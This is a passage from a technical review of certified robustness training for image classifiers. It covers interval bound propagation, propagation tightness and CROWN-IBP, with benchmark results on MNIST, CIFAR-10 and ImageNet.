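On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's verified error was almost four points higher than the published result of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues and level with the retrained one. IBP needed a much larger network to achieve even this. Its verified error was 56.43% with a small network and 54.78% with a medium one, compared with published polytope results of 52.75% and 46.59% for the same architectures. Gowal and colleagues write that, in their experience, the polytope method works better at small radii.

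The CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 leaves out Dvijotham and colleagues, who had published 73.33% verified error at a radius of 0.03, or 7.65/255. A smaller radius is easier, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but IBP's lead over this method is clearly smaller than its ten-point lead over Wong, Schmidt and colleagues.

The table omits Mirman and colleagues for a similar reason. They measured the radius after normalising the images, so their 0.03 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to roughly 2/255 on the usual scale. Gowal and colleagues give those results separately and report that IBP did significantly better.

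For each test radius, they also chose the training radius that gave the lowest verified error, and they describe no separate validation images for this choice. They did the same for the competing method. This may make all the results look slightly better than they should, and a gap of a few hundredths of a point, as on SVHN, is not meaningful.

Certified robustness came with much lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network misclassified half of the unperturbed images, while the same kind of network with ordinary training misclassified 16.66%. Adversarial training with PGD gave 20.33% clean error and 75.95% error under attack, compared with 65.23% under attack for the IBP network. IBP did better under attack only because the networks were of limited size. The best published PGD-trained network had 52.96% error under a 20-step attack, and the largest IBP network had 60.1% under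 the same attack.

### ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels

No one had yet certified a useful share of predictions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Gowal and colleagues trained a residual network with 1.8 million hidden units on images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, using a perturbation radius of 1/255. They verified the network with the interval bound because an exact solver was too slow for one that large.

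| Training method | Clean error | Error under PGD attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | none obtained |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 51.52% | 70.03% | none obtained |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

The IBP network's verified error of 93.87% means that it certified about 6 images in 100. A classifier that always gives the same class has a verified error of 99.9%. The PGD-trained network kept its correct answer on about 30 images in 100 under attack, though there is no proof that a stronger attack would not do better. The IBP network was a poor classifier, and Gowal and colleagues call the results pale beside the 16.1% clean error of the best larger, non-robust networks. The experiment did show that IBP training could run at that scale and still certify some images.

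### Training time and network size

IBP's speed made these experiments possible. At the speeds measured on the small MNIST network, the 100-epoch MNIST schedule would take about six minutes with IBP, 14 minutes with seven-step PGD training, and three hours and 20 minutes with the method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues.

Gowal and colleagues spent the saving on larger networks and on trying more settings. They used three sizes:

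| Network | Layers before the output | Hidden units | Weights (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 8,300 | 471,000 |
| Medium | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 47,000 | 1.2 million |
| Large | 5 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 230,000 | 17 million |

They could not scale the polytope method beyond the medium network. Larger networks helped IBP considerably on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, its verified error was 72.93% for the small network, 72.33% for the medium one and 67.96% for the large one. All three are below the retrained polytope network's 79.21%, so IBP's lead at this radius did not depend on size alone.

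### What each part of the recipe contributes

Gowal and colleagues tested the parts of the recipe separately on MNIST at ε = 0.4, a large radius chosen to strain the method. They trained each version ten times and report the median verified error, computed with the interval bound. All the versions use the ε schedule. Versions without the cross-entropy use the loss of earlier methods instead, which applies the softplus function log(1 + e^(−m)) to each margin m separately.

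| Network | Softplus loss | Softplus loss, merged last layer | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, merged last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.09% | 26.21% | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | 20.24% | 19.96% | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| Large | 18.32% | 18.03% | 16.39% | 16.33% |

Cross-entropy brought the larger gain at every size, 4.42 points on the small network and about two on each of the others. In the softplus loss, the gradient on one margin doesn't depend on the other margins. In cross-entropy, the total gradient across the margins is limited, and most of it goes to the classes closest to overtaking the true one. This may be why cross-entropy does better, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

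The effect of merging the last layer depended on network size. Merging reduced the verified error by 3.88 points on the small network with the softplus loss, but by only 0.06 points on the large network with cross-entropy. The 0.06-point reduction is small compared with the variation across the ten runs, the middle half of which spanned 0.74 points with merging and 1.38 without. The median was lower with merging in all six comparisons, so the effect is probably real, but it is too small to matter much on large networks. Gowal and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that networks with more capacity adapt to a looser bound.

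The ε schedule mattered far more than either. Every network trained without it failed, and the best of them classified 11.35% of the test images correctly. MNIST's test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 images, so a network that always answers "one" gets exactly this score. The failed networks had apparently learned to ignore the image. A constant output has an interval of zero width, so ignoring the image is an easy way to avoid bounds that are too loose to be useful. Gowal and colleagues say the schedule is needed because the intervals in the middle layers of larger networks can explode.

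All these runs used one dataset and one radius. According to the paper's main text, cross-entropy helps on all the datasets, but the figures given for this cover only MNIST. The experiment also leaves out κ, whose effect on CIFAR-10 became clear only from the re-runs by Zhang and colleagues.

### Reproducing the CIFAR-10 results

The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 depends partly on long training. Gowal and colleagues report in their appendix that 350 epochs with batches of 50 images gave 71.70% verified error, nearly four points worse than the 67.96% reached with 3,200 epochs. The shorter run still takes a lot of compute, at 350,000 small-batch steps, but it does not need the 32 specialised chips used for the longer one.

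The original paper does not mention the other condition. Zhang and colleagues, who include Gowal and Stanforth from the DeepMind team, report in a footnote that the original team told them the published result needed an additional adversarial loss. The network was therefore also trained on images attacked with PGD, which adds the attack's computation to every step. Without this loss, the verified error was 72.91% with the exact solver and 73.52% with the interval bound.

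At 8/255, this cuts IBP's lead over the published result of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues from about ten points to about five. The 73.33% that Dvijotham and colleagues reported at a slightly smaller radius is almost level with IBP. The 350-epoch figure of 71.70% also becomes hard to interpret, because it is lower than what the full schedule reached without the extra PGD loss. The short run may have included that loss too, or the smaller batches may have helped, but Gowal and colleagues do not say which.

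Zhang and colleagues re-ran the recipe with the original code on the same large network. On MNIST they matched the published figures closely. With κ falling to 1/2, they got 8.47% verified error at ε = 0.3, compared with the original interval-bound figure of 8.21%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reduced the plain recipe's verified error from 73.52% to 72.68% by using smaller batches, halving the learning rate and lowering it later in training.

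At 2/255 they did not reach the published combination of 29.84% clean error and 55.88% verified error, again measured with the interval bound. When κ fell to 1/2, both errors were higher, at 33.77% clean and 58.48% verified. When κ fell to 0, the verified error was 55.19%, slightly below the published figure, but the clean error rose to 39.22%. Their footnote about the PGD loss concerns only the 8/255 result, so the cause of this gap remains unknown.

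## How training makes loose bounds tight

Interval bounds are very loose on an ordinary network, but on a network trained with IBP they give almost the same verified error as an exact solver. Gowal and colleagues computed both figures for their best networks:

| Test set and radius | Interval bound | Exact solver | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.05 |
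| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 1.75 |

The two figures agree best for networks trained at a large radius. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the solver certified only 48 more than the interval bound at 8/255, but 590 more at 2/255. The first MNIST row comes from the network trained at 0.2 and the others from the one trained at 0.4. Krukowski and colleagues also report that interval bounds give reasonable estimates on robustly trained networks and fail on ordinary ones.

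The comparison covers only the verdicts. An IBP box can be several times too wide and still give the right verdict if the margins are large. To look at the boxes directly, Gowal and colleagues trained a toy network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. They used 13 random points in a square as training data and a perturbation radius of 0.08. At several stages of training, they densely sampled the allowed inputs around one point, plotted the outputs and drew the IBP box around them. The box was far too large at first but fitted the outputs much more closely later.

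IBP training also made the filters in the first convolutional layer of their image classifiers extremely sparse, meaning that most of the filters' weights were close to zero. Gowal and colleagues conclude that IBP "strongly limits the capacity" of a network and that larger networks are therefore often preferable. Other methods had a similar effect. The polytope method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues produced the sparsest filters on MNIST, and adversarial training also produced sparse ones.

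### Propagation tightness

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* offers an explanation of how the weights adapt, based on propagation tightness τ. This is the width of the smallest box containing every output the network can produce, divided by the width of the IBP box. At τ = 1 the two boxes are equally wide, and at τ = 0.1 the IBP box is ten times as wide.

In a deep linear network, which is a stack of weight matrices with no activation functions, the exact radius for two layers is |W₂W₁|ε, and IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. The contribution of input j to the radius of output i is ε times one of these two sums:

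$$\Big|\sum_k (W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\Big| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_k \big|(W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\big|$$

Each term belongs to one path from input j through hidden neuron k to output i. Paths with opposite signs cancel in the exact radius (left) but not in the IBP radius (right). With more layers, the exact radius uses the absolute value of the whole product, while IBP uses the product of the absolute values.

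For the two-neuron network that IBP failed to certify, W₂W₁ is (0, 2) and |W₂||W₁| is (2, 2), so at ε = 0.4 the tightness is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5.

Tightness compares the radius of the IBP box with that of the exact box. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles both radii, so their ratio stays the same. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* contrasts this with the measure that Shi and colleagues use, the width of the IBP box itself. Smaller weights make that box narrower, but no closer to the exact one in relative terms.

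### The condition on weight signs

IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network, for every input box, if and only if all paths with nonzero weight between any given input and output have the same sign. Such a network is called propagation invariant. It can have some negative weights. A network with no negative weights always satisfies the condition, but it can represent far fewer functions.

This restricts the function that the network computes. Take two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that none of the weights connecting them is zero. Through any one hidden neuron there are four paths, one for each pair of an input and an output. Each of the four weights involved occurs in two of these paths, so the product of all four paths is a perfect square and must be positive. If IBP is exact, each path has the same sign as the corresponding entry of W₂W₁, so the product of those four entries must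 be positive too. The researchers give this matrix as an example of one that breaks the rule:

$$W_2W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only one of its four entries is negative, so the product is negative and the IBP box is too wide.

When no entry is zero, the signs of one row and one column therefore determine all the others. A matrix with 100 rows and 100 columns has only 199 free signs out of 10,000. Any two outputs must move in the same direction for every input, or in opposite directions for every input. Of three class scores, at least two would then rise and fall together whichever pixel changes, and those classes would differ only in how much their scores move. With more than two layers the condition is stricter, because more paths must agree in sign.

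Zero weights can make the bounds for the matrix above exact. If the first layer computes the matrix and the second layer copies each hidden neuron to its own output, every input has a single path to each output. The network needs enough hidden neurons to keep these paths separate. This may partly explain why sparse filters and wide layers suit IBP, although these experiments did not test that link directly.

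### Tightness before training

Networks start training with random weights, and random signs are a long way from the condition. For a two-layer linear network with normally distributed weights and d hidden neurons, the expected exact radius divided by the expected IBP radius is

$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}{d\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}}$$

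where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. IBP adds up d positive terms, so its radius grows in proportion to d. The exact radius comes from a sum of d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so it grows only like the square root of d. With two hidden neurons the ratio is 0.79. With 500, about the width of the last hidden layer in CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that most studies of certified training use, it is 0.056.

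Tightness falls exponentially with depth. For L linear layers whose narrowest hidden layer has d neurons, it is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. Seven layers of width 500 therefore have a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002, so the IBP box is more than 5,000 times too wide. This limit does not depend on the variance of the weights, so initialising with smaller weights cannot raise tightness.

A ReLU network behaves similarly at this stage. With random weights, about half of the hidden neurons are inactive for any given input, which halves the number of paths. The tightness of a wide two-layer network is then √2 (about 1.414) times that of the linear case. Simulations on MNIST gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

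Gowal and colleagues suggested using a tighter but slower relaxation in the first stage of training deeper and wider networks, where the intervals can explode.

### Why IBP training raises tightness

The researchers also prove that IBP training favours higher tightness in a deep linear network, under strong assumptions. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss at radius ε. R(0) is then the ordinary loss, and the difference between the two is the extra loss that the box adds. According to the theorem,

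$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta \big(R(\varepsilon) - R(0)\big),\; \nabla_\theta \tau \big\rangle \le 0$$

A small gradient step that reduces the extra loss therefore cannot reduce the tightness.

The theorem assumes that tightness is the same for every input-output pair, which will not hold exactly in real networks. It also assumes that a change in the weights has a much larger relative effect on the IBP radii than on the exact ones. If the network enlarges a perturbation by a factor of at most M, it is enough for the relative change in the exact coefficients to be at most 1/(1 + 4M) of the relative change in the IBP coefficients, which is one fifth for M = 1.

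The theorem relies heavily on the second assumption, because if training can shrink the IBP box while the exact box barely moves, the ratio of the exact box's size to the IBP box's size has to rise. The theorem also leaves out the ordinary loss, which affects the weights at the same time. The researchers have since formalised all their proofs in Lean, where a computer checks each step. This makes a mistake in the derivation unlikely but does not make the assumptions more realistic, so the case for the effect depends mainly on experiments.

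### From linear to ReLU networks

The exact box of a ReLU network usually takes too much computation to find, and tightness varies from image to image. Tightness is therefore measured locally. If the perturbation is small enough, no neuron switches on or off, and the network is affine around the image. The linear formulas then apply once the neurons that are inactive for that image are deleted. For two layers, the tightness of each output is the corresponding entry of |W₂DW₁|**1** divided by that of |W₂|D|W₁|**1**, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one, and **1** is a vector of ones.

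This ignores unstable neurons, where the ReLU rule adds looseness. To measure the effect, the researchers used a mixed-integer solver to compute the true tightness of a three-layer network. On MNIST, after training at ε = 0.05, the local figure was off by at most 0.5% at radii up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the error stayed below 0.3% for a network trained with PGD, and the local figure was about 1.2% too high for one trained with IBP.

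These checks cover small radii. The CIFAR-10 check extends to 0.01, about 2.6/255, and standard MNIST benchmarks go up to 0.3. The researchers argue that the approximation should hold more widely because only about 1% of neurons are unstable in typical certified networks. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) provide some support in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that re-tuned the main methods. They estimated the share of unstable neurons from 50 random perturbations per image. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with a strong adversarial method. For certified networks, the sampled estimate was also very close to the upper limit from the interval bounds, so IBP misclassified few stable neurons as unstable.

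The theorems about the sign condition and about training hold only for linear networks. Only the local formula, the √2 result for random weights and the experimental trends carry over to ReLU networks.

### Tightness and accuracy after training

Before training, the tightness of CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers can be so small that plotting it takes an axis running down to 10⁻¹⁸. After IBP training at a perturbation radius of 2/255, it is between about 0.7 and 1.

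They also trained three-layer networks at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP, tightness rose with the radius until it reached 0.98, at which point the network was almost propagation invariant. With PGD training, tightness hardly changed. The increase under IBP came with a severe loss of clean accuracy, and at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255) the strong constraint also lowered certified accuracy. At radii of 0.01 and above, easier certification more than made up for the loss, and certified accuracy was higher.

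A second experiment compared five training methods on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. COLT uses zonotopes instead of interval bounds. IBP-R, the method from *IBP Regularization*, adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training. SABR first looks for a high-loss input with a PGD attack, then applies IBP to a small box around that input, with a radius that is a fraction λ of ε. SABR's loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still sound because a separate verifier computes them on the full box after training.

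| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | none given | 0.007 | 69.3% | none given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

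Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. At 2/255, the method with the highest certified accuracy has a tightness of only 0.033, while at 8/255 the two tightest methods beat the others in certified accuracy by more than three points. The accuracies of COLT and IBP-R are published figures and the others come from new runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

IBP's tightness is lower at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255. This also fits the comparison with the exact solver, in which the networks of Gowal and colleagues showed a gap of almost six points between the interval bound and the solver at 2/255.

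### Width and depth

A deeper or wider network can represent more functions, so it should fit the training data better. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by measuring the share of training images that the interval bound certifies. As depth increased, this share rose up to seven layers and then fell, while tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose. This suggests that the deeper networks used more of their capacity to make the bounds tight. As width increased from half to 16 times that of CNN7, the share rose steadily, though by less each time, and tightness fell slowly.

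A calculation on linear networks helps explain why width matters. Suppose the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a much larger input space. A layer with k neurons can then encode every data point without loss, and a second layer can reconstruct it. But these layers enlarge an input box of radius ε. If the subspace has a random orientation, the exact output radius is ε times a factor that grows like √k, and the IBP radius is about 2k/π times ε. For k = 10, these factors are about 2.5 and 6.4. Only a layer as wide as the input can avoid this growth entirely, by copying every coordinate.

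The researchers then widened CNN7 fourfold on MNIST and twofold on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives certified accuracy:

| Test set and radius | IBP, standard width | IBP, wider | SABR, standard width | SABR, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.10% | 98.23% | 98.20% | 98.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.26% | 93.35% | 93.38% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.85% | 56.18% | 62.84% | 63.28% |
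| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.17% | 33.98% | 34.12% | 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.46% | 19.92% | 21.21% | 21.36% |

IBP-R gained the most from added width, with certified accuracy rising from 60.87% to 62.03% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The paper reports that width improves certified accuracy in all settings, but its own result for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell by 0.19 points. The gains are small, and the paper compares their size to several years of progress in training methods.

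Narrow networks benefit far more from added width than wide ones do. In a fully connected network with six hidden layers on MNIST at ε = 0.1, going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89% and clean accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31%, while tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803.

### Training with less tightness

If tight bounds reduce accuracy, a method that needs less tightness should do better, as long as a stronger verifier can still certify the network. This is easy to test with SABR, which becomes IBP training at λ = 1 and PGD training at λ = 0. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, reducing λ from 1 to 0.4 raised both clean and certified accuracy, while tightness fell below 0.5. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of tightness, because a smaller λ also makes the loss less pessimistic.

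Tightness depends mostly on λε, the size of the box that training sends through the network, and not on ε, the radius at which the network is meant to be robust. SABR with λ = 0.25 at 8/255 uses the same size of box as IBP at 2/255, and the two reach roughly the same tightness. The pattern was the same on MNIST, except at radii above 0.2. Very tight bounds therefore result from training on large boxes, and a network can be robust without them.

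The CTBENCH experiments extend the comparison to more methods, each carefully tuned. At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that methods with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, all the networks were much tighter and the relation was unclear. Networks with similar tightness sometimes differed considerably in certified accuracy, and the least tight network was not always the best.

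The accuracies follow the same pattern. At 2/255, SABR reached 77.86% clean and 63.61% certified accuracy, compared with 67.49% and 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255, SABR still had higher clean accuracy (52.71% against 48.51%), but certified accuracy was almost identical (35.34% and 35.28%).

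## CROWN-IBP: a tighter bound while the perturbation grows

Interval bounds are loosest at the start of training, when a loss computed from them gives gradient descent little useful direction. Zhang and colleagues built CROWN-IBP to use a tighter bound during this stage. It computes the ranges of the hidden neurons with IBP, then uses CROWN to compute a second bound, on the margins alone. CROWN, a verification method from 2018, replaces each activation function with straight lines and works backwards from the output to the input.

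### Two straight lines for each unstable neuron

The first pass is ordinary IBP. It gives every hidden neuron an interval [l, u] for its input ẑ. A stable neuron is already linear on its interval and needs no relaxation. For an unstable neuron, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

$$\alpha \hat z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z) \;\le\; \frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

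The upper line is the slanted side of Wong and Kolter's triangle. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 keeps it below the ReLU. CROWN uses α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 otherwise, to leave the smaller area between the line and the ReLU. For an input range of [−1, 3], the lower line is ẑ and the upper line is 0.75(ẑ + 1). For [−3, 1], the lower line is 0 and the upper line is 0.25(ẑ + 3).

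### The backward pass

The second pass finds a lower bound on each margin as follows.

1. Merge the last layer with the margin, so that the margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output in the sum with one of its lines. Use the lower line if the output has a positive weight and the upper line if it has a negative one, so that the new sum never exceeds the margin.
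3. The sum is now a linear function of the inputs to that hidden layer. Write those inputs in terms of the outputs of the layer before, and collect the coefficients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the pixels remain. The result has the form a·x + c.
5. Find the minimum of this function over the box around the clean image x₀, which is a·x₀ + c − ε Σ|aⱼ|.

The improvement comes from step 3. When an input affects the margin through two paths with opposite signs, its coefficients cancel in that step. IBP loses this cancellation because it takes absolute values at every layer, while the backward pass takes them only once, at the end.

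CROWN-IBP certifies the two-neuron network that IBP failed to certify. The margin is z₁ − z₂ + 1, the hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the clean input is (1, 0), and ε is 0.4. Both neurons are active throughout the perturbation region, so when the backward pass substitutes their inputs, x₁ cancels and 2x₂ + 1 remains. The lower bound is 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, which is the exact minimum, compared with −0.6 from IBP.

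Unstable neurons make the backward pass inexact. At ε = 0.6, both hidden neurons have the input range [−0.2, 2.2]. The output z₁ has a positive weight in the margin, so the backward pass replaces it with its lower line, x₁ + x₂. The output z₂ has a negative weight, so the backward pass replaces it with its upper line, which has slope 2.2/2.4, or about 0.917. Collecting the terms gives approximately 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ + 0.817, whose minimum over the box is −0.3. The true minimum is −0.2, so the network is no longer robust at this radius. The backward pass gives a bound that is only 0.1 too low, while IBP's bound of −1.2 is 1.0 too low.

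### Mixing the two bounds

The training loss uses both bounds. If m_IBP is the vector of lower bounds on the margins from the interval pass and m_CROWN the one from the backward pass, the loss is

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(-[(1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN}}],\; y\big)$$

As in the 2018 recipe, κ weights the clean loss. The new weight β balances the two bounds. Setting β = 1 uses only the backward bound, and β = 0 recovers IBP training. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the second term still cannot fall below the worst-case loss.

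In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, the second term is about 1.04 with β = 0 and 0.60 with β = 1. With β = 1/2, the mixed margin is −0.2 and this term is about 0.80.

Usually β falls linearly from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up, while ε rises to its target. The backward bound therefore gets most of the weight early, when the interval bound is loosest, and almost none by the end, when the network has adapted. Zhang and colleagues tracked the average difference between the two bounds while training one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. The backward bound was much tighter at the start of the ramp-up, but the difference shrank almost to zero by the end.

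The CROWN-IBP paper gives two reasons for moving to IBP instead of keeping the tighter bound throughout. IBP training had done better than training on linear relaxations at large radii, perhaps because the relaxations restrict the weights too much. Moving to IBP is also faster, since the backward bounding pass is unnecessary once β reaches 0.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the polytope method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues had done better than IBP, so Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout training and certified the test images with the backward bound. They chose the final value of β from such earlier results and did not search for the best one.

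### The cost of the backward pass

Full CROWN does not take the hidden ranges from IBP. It runs a backward pass for every hidden neuron too, as if that neuron were an output. Suppose a network has L layers of n neurons and K classes. An ordinary forward pass takes on the order of Ln² multiplications, and the approximate costs of the two methods are

$$\text{full CROWN: } Ln^2(Ln + K), \qquad \text{CROWN-IBP's backward pass: } Ln^2K$$

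For a network with seven layers of 500 neurons and ten classes, full CROWN takes about as long as 3,500 forward passes, while the backward pass of CROWN-IBP takes as long as ten. Training needs only a lower bound on the margins, which halves the time again compared with computing both bounds.

Convolutions increase CROWN-IBP's efficiency advantage over full CROWN. Full CROWN has to multiply the matrices of neighbouring convolutional layers, and graphics cards have no efficient operation for that. The backward pass in CROWN-IBP starts from a small matrix with one row per class and can carry it through each convolution using transposed convolution, which deep learning libraries already provide.

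In practice, training with CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with IBP, not ten times as the formula suggests, partly because the backward pass runs only during the ramp-up. Zhang and colleagues timed IBP, CROWN-IBP and the polytope method on some MNIST networks. The slowest of these took 17 minutes to train with IBP, 61 minutes with CROWN-IBP and almost 45 hours with the polytope method, even with random projections to speed it up. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues' large network took 11 hours to train with IBP and 25 hours with CROWN-IBP, on four graphics cards.

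### Results against IBP

Zhang and colleagues trained the large network with both methods, using the DeepMind code. They tried three schedules for κ: zero throughout, falling from 1 to 1/2, and falling from 1 to 0. The table gives the network with the lowest verified error for each method.

| Test set and radius | IBP, clean error | IBP, verified error | CROWN-IBP, clean error | CROWN-IBP, verified error |
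|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.12% | 8.47% | 1.82% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 2.74% | 14.80% | 2.17% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.22% | 55.19% | 28.48% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 68.97% | 78.12% | 66.06% | 76.80% |

CROWN-IBP had lower clean and verified error than IBP in every row. This also held for each of the three κ schedules when both methods used the same one.

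The largest gain, more than nine points at 2/255, is partly due to the verifier, because the IBP figure comes from the interval bound and the CROWN-IBP figure from the backward bound. With an exact solver, the IBP network of Gowal and colleagues had a verified error of 49.98% at this radius. CROWN-IBP's lead over that figure is about four points, although an exact solver might lower CROWN-IBP's error too. CROWN-IBP also only just matches the 46.11% verified error of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, but its clean error is lower, at 28.48% compared with 31.72%.

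CROWN-IBP's MNIST result at 0.4 used a schedule of 200 epochs instead of 100. With IBP's schedule, CROWN-IBP reached 12.84%, still two points better than IBP. The longer schedule made IBP one or two points worse, so the comparison used the schedule that suited each method.

No one had certified CIFAR-10 images at 16/255 before. Both errors in that row are lower than the 71.33% clean error and 78.22% verified error that Wong, Schmidt and colleagues had published for 8/255.

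Changing κ trades off clean error against verified error, so comparing single networks can mislead. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 33 networks with each method at 8/255, pairing each of three final values of κ with 11 starting values. At a verified error of 70%, the clean error was roughly 55% with IBP and 45% with CROWN-IBP. All these comparisons come from one group's tuning of both methods. A large study repeated the comparisons with new tuning in 2026.

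Zhang and colleagues also found that training at small radii on MNIST causes overfitting. One network trained with CROWN-IBP at a radius of 0.1 had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images. A small L1 penalty on the weights raised the training error to 0.98% and lowered the test error to 3.60%. Overfitting at small radii helps explain why Gowal and colleagues got better results on MNIST by training at a larger radius than the one they tested.

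### Stability across architectures and schedules

Small changes to the network or the schedule can greatly change the results of IBP training. To see whether the tighter early bound helps, Zhang and colleagues trained 18 architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, all small enough for one graphics card. They varied the ramp-up from 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST and from 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10, and used the same three κ schedules. They compared the best, median and worst verified error across the architectures, because reporting only the best network would hide the failures.

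The table shows the results with the longest ramp-ups and κ at zero throughout.

| Networks | IBP: best, median, worst | CROWN-IBP: best, median, worst |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, ten small | 10.54%, 12.02%, 20.47% | 8.87%, 11.29%, 16.83% |
| MNIST, 0.3, eight medium | 10.43%, 10.83%, 11.99% | 7.46%, 8.47%, 8.57% |
| MNIST, 0.4, ten small | 16.72%, 18.89%, 37.42% | 15.38%, 18.57%, 24.56% |
| MNIST, 0.4, eight medium | 15.17%, 16.54%, 18.98% | 12.96%, 13.43%, 14.25% |
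| CIFAR-10, 8/255, nine small | 72.07%, 73.34%, 73.88% | 71.28%, 72.15%, 73.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, eight medium | 72.75%, 73.23%, 73.82% | 70.79%, 71.61%, 72.29% |

All 18 comparisons favour CROWN-IBP. The largest improvement is for the small networks on MNIST at 0.4, where the highest verified error fell by almost 13 points but the median barely changed. The tighter bound mainly prevented bad runs on these networks, while it improved every run on the medium ones.

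On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the differences in the table are at most two points, but IBP failed badly with a different setting, in which κ ended at 1/2. One medium IBP network classified almost half of the images correctly (54.12% clean error) but could certify only about 2% of all images (97.93% verified error). The worst CROWN-IBP network in the same group had a verified error of 76.66%.

Short ramp-ups hurt IBP most when the loss had no clean term (κ = 0). In that setting, some of the networks did not converge reliably. CROWN-IBP did better than IBP at every ramp-up length.

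To test the effect of the random starting weights, Zhang and colleagues trained ten small MNIST networks five times each with CROWN-IBP. The standard deviation of the verified error stayed below one percentage point for every network and radius. They did not repeat this with IBP, so the test shows that CROWN-IBP is reproducible but not that it is more reproducible than IBP.

### Loss fusion for many classes

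The backward pass needs one row of coefficients for every wrong class, so its time and memory grow in proportion to the number of classes. This is manageable with ten classes, but TinyImageNet has 200 and ImageNet has 1,000.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removed this dependence with a technique called loss fusion. The cross-entropy loss depends on the margins only through one number:

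$$L = \log S, \qquad S = 1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-m_j}$$

An upper bound on S gives an upper bound on the loss, so bounding each margin separately is unnecessary. The backward pass can start from S as if it were the network's only output.

This requires a linear upper bound on each term of the sum. IBP supplies an interval for each margin m, and because e^(−m) curves upwards, it lies below the straight line joining its two ends on that interval. Replacing every exponential with its line turns the sum into a single weighted sum of margins, so only one row of coefficients has to be carried back to the pixels. The computation is then a small multiple of an ordinary forward pass, however many classes there are.

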